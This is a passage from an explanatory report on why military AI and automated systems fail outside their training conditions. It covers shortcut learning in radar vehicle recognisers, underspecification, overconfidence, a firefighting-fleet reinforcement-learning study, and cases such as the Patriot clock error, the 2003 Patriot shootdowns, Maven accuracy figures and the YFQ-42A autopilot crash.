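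Engineers who know about railway wagons can collect more such images or give each one extra weight. With a weight of 10,000, one such image would count for about a tenth as much as all the others together. But this only works for events that somebody has thought of, and Matthiesen and colleagues consider it futile to generate artificial examples of events that nobody can anticipate. The only statistical method they see left is to keep learning after deployment. They also cite evidence that two widely used learning methods cannot adapt to severe changes in their environment. One is Proximal Policy Optimization, which was used in the firefighting experiment described below.

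### Cues that hold only in the training data

A recogniser can learn the wrong thing even from common situations. Suppose engineers photograph tanks mostly on a muddy range and trucks mostly on roads, so that the ground matches the vehicle in 95 percent of the images. Suppose also that the vehicle's shape, which is often blurry, identifies it correctly in 90 percent, and that the two cues go wrong independently. When they disagree, the ground is right about twice as often as the shape, so the rule with the lowest average error uses only the ground. It scores 95 percent on the test set. In a country where tanks and trucks appear on every kind of ground, it would be right half the time, whereas a rule based on shape would still be right 90 percent of the time.

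*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions get harder. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks were excellent evidence in the training images, but they would be missing if the network had to make the diagnosis itself.

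In the tank example, the network takes the shortcut because the shape is blurry. Networks also take shortcuts when the proper cue would be enough by itself, which is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two causes in simple linear classifiers. The first is geometric. Separating thousands of examples by shape takes larger weights than separating a few exceptions, and training tends towards small weights, so the classifier uses the background for most examples and the shape for the exceptions. The second is statistical. Gradient descent quickly picks up a cue that works for most examples and then takes a very long time to drop it.

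More recent work suggests that a network's answers on the exceptions remain fragile even after it has learned to get them right. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) slightly disturbed the inputs to fully trained networks. Their answers flipped far more often on examples that went against the shortcut, and the networks had in effect memorised these examples one by one. Kumar used the flips to find such examples and gave them more weight in training. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the species, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. Training with labels that identify the groups gave 85.8 percent.

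Radar is the best-documented military case. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes, and for over 25 years researchers have tested vehicle recognisers on MSTAR, a public collection of such images with ten types of military vehicle. Networks now score about 99 percent on it. As early as 2004, researchers showed that several recognition methods owed much of their score to the ground around the vehicles. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traced the effect to the ground's texture and to the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, both of which carry information about the vehicle type.

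*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the test with a modern network. Each image was 128 pixels wide, and Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels in both training and testing, which left a thin frame of ground and no vehicle. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, a network given only the background scored 63.3 percent, against 2.5 percent for guessing.

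Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes of the newer collection and tested them on three cluttered ones.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background lowers the score by two points in familiar scenes and raises it by eight in new ones, so the background misleads the network in new scenes. But reliance on the background explains only a small part of the collapse, since a network shown little except the vehicle still loses 64 points when the scene changes. The "vehicle only" square does include some ground, because it is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle takes up about 45. A vehicle's own echoes may also look different in different surroundings.

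Accuracy also falls sharply as the viewing angle moves away from those used in training. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate at that angle. With equal amounts of training data, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. An aircraft changes its viewing angle simply by flying higher or closer.

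### Many models with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues found in 2020 that two networks with the same design and training data often fail in different ways, which shortcuts alone don't explain. They attribute this to underspecification, which means that many different models do equally well on the training data and the test, and arbitrary details such as the random starting parameters determine which one training produces.

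They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. If infections grow by about 10 percent a day, the values $\beta=0.2$ and $D=10$ days fit exactly, and so do $\beta=1.1$ and $D=1$ day. Fitting the early data more carefully cannot show which pair is right, yet about 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 0.4 percent with the second.

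D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large, at 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. Two copies typically disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary photographs and about 51 percent of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

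The two explanations require different remedies. In the muddy-range example, every well-optimised detector has the same flaw, and removing it lowers the test-set score by five points. Under underspecification, some of the models that score equally well are sound, but the test set cannot distinguish them from the flawed ones. Engineers could find the sound models with additional stress tests, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that they can choose one without losing accuracy in familiar conditions.

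Shaya's radar experiments roughly indicate how much each explanation contributes. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy grew from 0.1 points in the training scenes to 0.8 points in the new ones, as expected from underspecification. But average accuracy fell by 74 points, so nearly all of the loss was common to all three networks. Three networks allow only a rough comparison, but picking the best seed would clearly not have fixed this recogniser.

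Underspecification also makes software updates risky. If a force retrains its recogniser to identify a new type of vehicle, the updated version may get the same test score as the old one but show a different pattern of errors in fog. Crews who had learned when to distrust the old version would have to learn this again for the new one.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with low confidence, because the system can then hold fire or ask a person. Recognisers usually compute their confidence in a way that gives no such protection. A two-label detector turns an internal score $z$ into a probability with

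$$P(\text{tank})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the probability of a truck is whatever is left over. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that the detector uses only the vehicle's length in metres and has learned $z=4(\text{length}-6.5)$. A vehicle 7 metres long gets an 88 percent probability of being a tank. A missile launcher 12 metres long, unlike anything in the training data, gets more than 99.9999 percent. The formula treats distance from the boundary between tanks and trucks as evidence, even where there were no examples of either.

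Shortcuts also distort confidence. Suppose the muddy-range detector combines the ground and the shape correctly for its training conditions. Its average confidence on test images is 95 percent, which matches its accuracy. In the country where the ground carries no information, its average confidence is still 84 percent, but it is right only half the time. When the two cues disagree there, its confidence is 68 percent and it is right one time in ten.

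Checking a network's confidence on familiar data does not show how reliable that confidence will be on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and compared the predicted probabilities with the real frequencies. For two of the networks, the match was almost identical on the four camera types in the training data, but on a fifth type that neither had encountered, their probabilities were off in clearly different ways.

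Shaya studied a gap that military recognisers are likely to have, in which the reference library contains most vehicles from every angle but a few from only some angles. The networks trained on all 40 vehicle types at a low angle and on 30 of them at a steep angle as well. At the steep angle, accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when the training data had no steep images at all. The networks labelled 89.5 percent of the missing vehicles as one of the thirty types in the steep training images, apparently because the steep view had become a cue for those types. They did fairly well on the thirty, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but reports only the labels the networks chose, not the probabilities they assigned.

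The Air Force recogniser described at the beginning was right about 25 percent of the time with a new sensor, but it estimated its success rate at about 90 percent. Engineers can add software to detect unfamiliar inputs, though it misses some kinds. They can also try to estimate a network's accuracy in new conditions without knowing the right answers, often from the network's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail where the data contain strong shortcuts. On groups of images without strong shortcuts, the five methods it examined ranked networks fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

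### A firefighting fleet trained in one place

Training conditions also shape what a system learns when it directs aircraft, although its decisions, unlike a recogniser's labels, change what happens next. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) studied this in *Brittle by Design?*, using a simulation of aerial firefighting from the German Aerospace Center. The simulation has no enemy, but the task resembles controlling an uncrewed military fleet. A central program, the coordinator, assigns tactics to ten aircraft as the situation changes.

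Five of the aircraft are seaplanes, which carry more water but need a long stretch of open water to refill. The other five are electric aircraft that take off vertically and can refill from ponds. All ten work in an area of ten by ten kilometres. Every ten minutes, for up to 24 hours, the coordinator receives the fire's position, the weather and each aircraft's location, and gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics. A tactic sets what to protect (such as towns, water sources or highly flammable vegetation), how to follow the fire and how to drop the water. Each aircraft then uses its tactic to pick its own targets.

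The score for a mission is

$$\text{MoE}=1-\tfrac14\,(\text{area}+\text{cost}+\text{emissions}+\text{casualties})-\text{escape},$$

where each of the four losses is a fraction of the worst possible loss in that region, and "escape" is 1 if the fire leaves the map and 0 otherwise. A score near 1 means a small fire with little damage. A negative score means that the fire escaped.

The coordinator learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying tactics in the simulator and receiving the change in score as a reward. The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). One network, the actor, gives a probability for each tactic in each situation, and a second, the critic, predicts how well the mission will go from there. If a tactic turns out better than the critic predicted, its "advantage" $\hat A$ is positive and the algorithm makes it more likely. Let $r$ be the tactic's new probability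 divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(r\hat A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\bigr),$$

where "clip" keeps $r$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the algorithm gains nothing by making a successful tactic more than 20 percent likelier in one update, which keeps learning stable.

Çetinkaya and colleagues trained coordinators in two regions. The Palisades scenario recreates the Los Angeles fire of January 2025, and the Pyrenees scenario is an invented fire near a small mountain town. Ignition points and wind vary from one fire to the next. The Pyrenees scenario is much harder, and the fleet is too small for most of its fires. One coordinator trained only on Palisades, one only on the Pyrenees and one on both at once, each for 150,000 simulated fires. All three then fought the same 1,000 new fires per region,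 with their parameters fixed. Two other programs fought the same fires for comparison: one chose tactics at random, and the other followed a fixed rule under which seaplanes protect towns and electric aircraft protect water sources. A third region, the Greek island of Salamis, was new to every coordinator. The table gives mean scores.

| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Palisades and Pyrenees together | Salamis |
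|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.429 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.480 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.495 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.382 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.369 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained in Palisades contained 98.1 percent of the fires there. In the Pyrenees it contained only 6.2 percent, close to the 5.5 percent for random tactics, and scored significantly worse than the fixed rule. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees contained 15.5 percent of the fires there and 95.5 percent in Palisades. In Palisades it scored significantly lower than the Palisades coordinator, but kept about three quarters of that coordinator's lead over random tactics. On Salamis, the Palisades coordinator did worse than random tactics, while the other two coordinators scored well above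 the fixed rule.

The coordinator trained on both regions matched each specialist in that specialist's region, with no measurable loss in performance, although it had the same total number of training fires. Learning in Palisades had levelled off after about 50,000 fires, so the specialist's remaining 100,000 added little, and the combined coordinator could use much of its training on the other region. In Shaya's radar experiments, by contrast, images were scarce. A fixed number per vehicle had to cover several viewing angles, and spreading them over more angles brought no improvement.

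The order of training mattered too. A coordinator that spent the first half of its training on Palisades and the second half on the Pyrenees scored 0.467 over the two regions, less than the Pyrenees specialist's 0.480. Çetinkaya and colleagues suspect that it partly forgot the first region while learning the second. Such forgetting would be a concern for a force that retrains its software each time the enemy changes tactics.

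Training with too little variety within a single region also reduced performance. A coordinator trained on one fixed ignition point in the Pyrenees scored 0.927 on that fire and −0.069 when fires started elsewhere in the same four square kilometres. Hotter, drier and windier weather lowered all the coordinators' scores. In Palisades, the three trained coordinators dropped from at least 0.943 to between 0.326 and 0.380, but stayed ahead of the fixed rule and random tactics, which fell below 0.15.

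Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that an easy region puts little pressure on a coordinator to learn good tactics, since almost anything works there. That is plausible, but with only two training regions, the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effects of other differences in terrain, wind and layout. The coordinators also received an input that identified the region. This input never changed while a specialist was being trained, so the specialist could not learn how to respond to a change, which may explain some of the loss in new regions. Each specialist was also trained only once, so the statistical tests account for chance variation in the fires but not in the random seed, whose effect D'Amour and colleagues found to be greatest in unfamiliar conditions. The collapse of the Palisades specialist is too large for this to be a major concern, but the seed could explain the combined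 coordinator's lead of 0.015 over the Pyrenees specialist.

In the simulation, the coordinator has perfect information and the aircraft always follow its commands. Real missions would add lost links and false reports, and the experiment did not test how any of the coordinators would perform under those conditions.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

The muddy-range detector gains five points of accuracy but loses robustness, while the coordinator trained on both regions had no such tradeoff. Researchers have argued since about 2018 over which case is typical, and they have sometimes defined robustness differently.

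In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) defined robustness as accuracy when an adversary may change every number in the input by a small amount. They proved that for some data, robustness and ordinary accuracy unavoidably conflict. In their example, each input belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$. One strong cue has the right sign 95 percent of the time, and many weak cues are each only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,000 weak cues, each with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1, their average has the right sign 99.9 percent of the time. An adversary who can shift each weak cue by 0.06 moves its mean to 0.03 in the wrong direction, and the average is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

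A cleverer classifier does not help. The strong cue misleads in 5 percent of cases, so a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong. In the other four fifths it has to go against the strong cue. Now the adversary takes a case in which the strong cue is right and reverses the weak ones. To the classifier this looks exactly like a case with a misleading strong cue, so it goes against the strong cue at least four times in five and is wrong. Its accuracy under attack cannot exceed $0.95\times0.2$, or 19 percent. In general, a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

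$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong cue. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95 percent with or without an attack. The last four points of ordinary accuracy therefore cost at least 76 points under attack, and more training data would not change that.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They found that in common image collections, the distances between images of different classes are larger than the changes that attackers in such experiments may make. If every possible tank image differs from every possible truck image by more than $2r$, a classifier that labels an input by the nearest possible image is always right, and stays right after any change smaller than $r$. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from the training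 methods, not the data.

The two results are compatible because the classes overlap in one and are separate in the other. Which result applies to a weapon depends on whether its classes of target overlap. If the enemy can alter only a few pixels, tanks and trucks probably remain separate. But a crew with netting, panels and a few hours can change a tank's appearance by far more than any $r$ in these experiments, and Yang and colleagues' argument does not cover that case.

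Other researchers have studied changes in conditions that occur naturally, without an adversary. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, including on satellite images and wildlife photographs. The models that did better in familiar conditions nearly always did better in unfamiliar ones, whatever their design or amount of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for microscope images of tissue. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which the models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in unfamiliar ones. They also pointed out that researchers often keep only the models with the best scores in familiar conditions, and so would miss this pattern.

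D'Amour and colleagues' results are compatible with the line that Miller and colleagues found, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy in familiar conditions varied widely. The 50 copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment differed by only tenths of a point in familiar conditions, which was too little to predict which would do better in unfamiliar ones. A buyer can therefore expect a much better recogniser to be better in fog as well, but cannot tell from scores of 95.1 and 95.2 percent which of two recognisers will do better there.

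A model can also lose more accuracy than others in bad conditions and still be more accurate than they are. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound, when some of the input is missing or noisy. The more accurate models mostly stayed ahead, but several of them lost accuracy faster than models that started lower. In an invented example, one recogniser falls from 95 to 70 percent accuracy and another from 85 to 68. The first is still better, but a commander who relied on its original accuracy would overestimate it by 25 points, compared with 17 for the second.

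Whether accuracy and robustness rise together seems to depend on where the extra accuracy comes from. Making better use of a vehicle's shape improves a recogniser everywhere, while making better use of the ground helps only where the ground still predicts which vehicle is present. In Shaya's table, adding the background raised accuracy from 94.7 to 96.8 percent in familiar scenes but lowered it from 30.8 to 22.8 percent in new ones. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes a similar argument in causal terms and recommends training on features that cause the right answer, because these stay informative when the surroundings change. This is sound advice when engineers know which features these are, as they do for a tank on mud, but the features are less obvious in a radar image where the vehicle's echoes mix with those of the ground.

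### Do large, broadly trained models escape the problem?

Training on two regions helped the firefighting coordinator in a third region. General-purpose models learn from much broader data, including a large part of the internet, so fewer situations should be new to them.

Broad training does help. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a larger network first trained on some 300 million images scored 86.2 percent on ordinary photographs, about 10 points more than the standard network. Its advantage was greater in unfamiliar conditions, with scores of 52.0 percent against 25.9 on objects in unusual settings and 55.5 against 19.7 on pixelated images. But differences between random seeds persisted, and were still about twenty times as large on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

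A model with broad training can still rely on shortcuts. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model that learned from about 180,000 radar images before any training on particular vehicles. It matched the ordinary network on whole images and was 4 to 6 points better when the vehicle was missing, so it had become better at using the background. In new scenes it reached only 16.8 percent, against 22.8 for the ordinary network, although it beats that network on the collection's own benchmark. Shaya suggests that the early training, in which the model fills in hidden parts of radar images, mainly taught it the texture of terrain. SARATR-X also learned from far less data than the leading general-purpose models, and from only one type of sensor, so its failure is weak evidence about them.

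The leading models also have practical limits, because a drone has to carry the model or stay in contact with it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, examines both options. Large models can make complex decisions in context, but they have not yet proved reliable at this in varying conditions, and they are too slow for many of a drone's tasks. Small models are fast enough but cannot handle many of the decisions that a real battlefield requires. More capable models need heavier, costlier chips that use more power, and small drones cannot carry them. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on most drones. This estimate does not cover whether the models will be fast or reliable enough.

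Until then, a small drone could use a leading model only over a radio link to a computer elsewhere, and the enemy can jam that link. The drone would then lose the model's broad knowledge under attack, when unfamiliar situations are most likely. GovAI expects militaries to combine the two approaches, with advanced autonomy appearing first on a few large, expensive aircraft and on drones linked to outside computers, while cheap drones carry narrower software. It also expects militaries to field less robust systems where mistakes would do less harm, for example in missions without weapons or in areas without civilians.

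GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for now, because AI models remain brittle in unpredictable conditions. The Carnegie Endowment likewise found in August 2026 that American drones still need significant pilot involvement, although their autonomy is improving.

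## Which military systems have failed outside the conditions they were built for?

Military systems have failed in unfamiliar conditions in war, flight tests and exercises, whereas the firefighting coordinators failed only in a simulator. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous systems pushed beyond the bounds of their programming may "fail, and fail badly".

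Tuning may not be the cause of such a failure. The designers may have given up performance in unlikely conditions to gain some in likely ones, like the defender who split a budget between missiles and drones. But they may also have had no data on the new conditions, or have made an ordinary mistake that did no harm until the conditions changed. One test is whether fixing the weakness would have made the system worse at its expected task. Tuning is a plausible cause if it would have, but not if the fix would have had almost no effect on performance.

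For each case, we need to find out which conditions the designers assumed, how the real conditions differed, what the system did, and why.

### A slow clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery that should have stopped the missile never fired.

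The Patriot is a mobile air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, engineers designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected a battery to run for a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place and faced Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

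When a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next. The radar processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it, but the system loses the target if the gate is in the wrong place.

The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds using registers only 24 binary digits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The GAO's figures match a value of one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by

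$$\frac{1}{10}-\frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}}=\frac{0.8}{2^{23}}\approx 9.54\times10^{-8}.$$

The clock counts 36,000 tenths every hour, so after $T$ hours the computed time lags by

$$36{,}000\,T\times 9.54\times10^{-8}\approx 0.00343\,T\ \text{seconds}.$$

The range gate shifts by this lag multiplied by the target's speed. The table gives the GAO's figures for a Scud, which imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The last column applies the same lag to an aircraft at Mach 2.

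| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift, Scud (metres) | Gate shift, Mach 2 aircraft (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

Patriot stops tracking a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The fault hardly mattered in the conditions the engineers expected. After four hours, the gate for a Mach 2 aircraft would have been off by about 9 metres. The shift at Dhahran was 75 times as large because the battery had run 25 times as long and the target was three times as fast.

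The GAO's explanation is missing a step. If every time in the calculation had been slow by the same fraction, subtracting one time from another would have nearly eliminated the error. Presumably some of the times were more accurate than others.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On February 11, data from Israeli crews showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this limit. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, a day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset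 the clock by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

The warning came from Israel because American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their own batteries, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

This was an ordinary fault that long use exposed, and it had little to do with tuning. The corrected software kept accurate time on the same computer, and the GAO mentions no loss of performance against aircraft. The fault still shows how narrow design conditions can be without anyone noticing. Engineers think of speed and altitude as conditions for an air-defence system, but they can easily overlook running time.

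### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated and published a short summary of its findings.

The Board found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were poorly suited to this war. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. A heavy missile attack would require both. But in the 30 days the Board examined, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

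The logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to one of the contractor's engineers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years at the Army Research Laboratory, recounts their conversation in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In a nuclear war, launching an interceptor by mistake matters far less than missing a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and targets are much harder to identify. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use that mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 war, when the mode appeared to have worked well against Scuds.

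The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew was allowed to fire in self-defence. Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire before someone had rechecked the target. This precaution contributed to the loss of the F-18. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found no missile and locked on to the F-18.

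Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, about one in 20,000. But those two were 18 percent of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same number of flights and mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 percent. As in the tank-and-truck example, a change in base rates can greatly change how often the same software is wrong when it fires.

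Tuning is a plausible part of the cause here, because giving people more control over Patriot can weaken its defense against missiles. The Board recommended more operator control. Hawley agrees that crews had trusted the system too much, but says that operators who intervene too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight.

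Other causes involved no such trade-off, because fixing them would not have made Patriot any worse against missiles. The equipment that identifies aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Board adds that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. Another case is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software.

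The Board judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements with ballistic missiles, and probably in the ninth. The missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991, as Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information argued at the time. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), which summarises Samson's analysis, adds that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Board accepts that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, but considers them somewhat demanding targets because crews had to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

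The Army later changed its training and added checks before firing. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

### Target recognisers in the wrong light

The engineers who wrote Patriot's rules could, in principle, have read them line by line to look for cases where they would fail. Engineers usually discover where a learned recogniser fails by testing it on new images.

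In the Air Force test reported in 2021, at least three things changed at once: the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. The recogniser was trained on oblique views of one missile and then had to find several from almost directly above. Nobody has published how much each change contributed to the result. In Shaya's radar experiments, a large change of angle alone produced a similar result.

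Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more worried by the program's confidence of about 90 percent than by its accuracy of about 25 percent. Under the rule for firing given earlier, a probability of 90 percent justifies firing unless a mistaken strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. A probability of 25 percent justifies it only if a missed target is more than three times as bad as a mistaken strike. Few commanders would fire on those terms near civilians or their own troops, but someone who trusted the program's confidence would not know that they were doing so.

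Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, also attributes the failure to training data, with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Missing data is therefore the most likely cause. More varied images might well have fixed the problem without lowering accuracy at the oblique angle, just as the firefighting coordinator trained on two regions matched both specialists. Getting those images is hard because the Air Force can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, as a car company can with pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

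Some accounts describe the test as closer to combat than it was. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a trial with data from a different sensor.

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets in images and other data. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

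The comparison doesn't include how well the analysts did in snow. A tank under snow is harder for anyone to recognise, so part of Maven's drop may be due to how little the images showed. If the analysts fell from 84 to 45 percent, Maven's relative drop would be about the same as theirs. If they stayed near 80, the problem would lie mainly in the software or its training data. Either way, armies routinely face bad weather and a targeting system has to work in it, so this looks more like the rare European traffic sign than the Chinese one.

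Air Force Times was still quoting these figures in spring 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released newer ones. They are too old to show how well Maven works now, and an early trial shows how quickly such figures can change. In late 2017, Maven software helped analysts in the Middle East with video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software was correct about 60 percent of the time after a few days and about 80 percent after just over a week, according to an account republished by UAS Vision. The developers updated it several times in between. This adaptation by the team, rather than by the software itself, is the kind of resilience that Woods describes.

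Good recognition would not have prevented every failure. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American cruise missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the site between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the target, and Air Force Times reported in the following weeks that they had received no official explanation. If the preliminary account is right, this was a form of concept shift, because the building's recorded location was accurate but its correct label had changed about a decade earlier.

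### An autopilot with 43 flights

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. On April 6, 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and test flights resumed in May.

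The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and carries out manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", the Shield AI and Collins Aerospace software that decides which manoeuvres to fly. The crash therefore provides little evidence about whether learned software can be trusted to make tactical decisions.

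General Atomics designed the YFQ-42's autopilot specially for that aircraft. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander calls it "more of a fighter autopilot", for sharp turns at high acceleration. It had flown about 43 times, whereas the standard autopilot on the company's long-endurance drones, which do not manoeuvre hard, had 9.3 million flight hours over nearly 700,000 sorties.

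The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion, which works backwards from the desired motion to the control movement that should produce it. In a simplified version, suppose that the aircraft's nose pitches up or down with an acceleration of

$$a=f+g\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the movement of the control surfaces, $g$ is their effect and $f$ is the acceleration with the surfaces in their neutral position. The autopilot has estimates $\hat f$ and $\hat g$. To get an acceleration of $a^*$, it commands $\delta=(a^*-\hat f)/\hat g$, and the aircraft's actual response is

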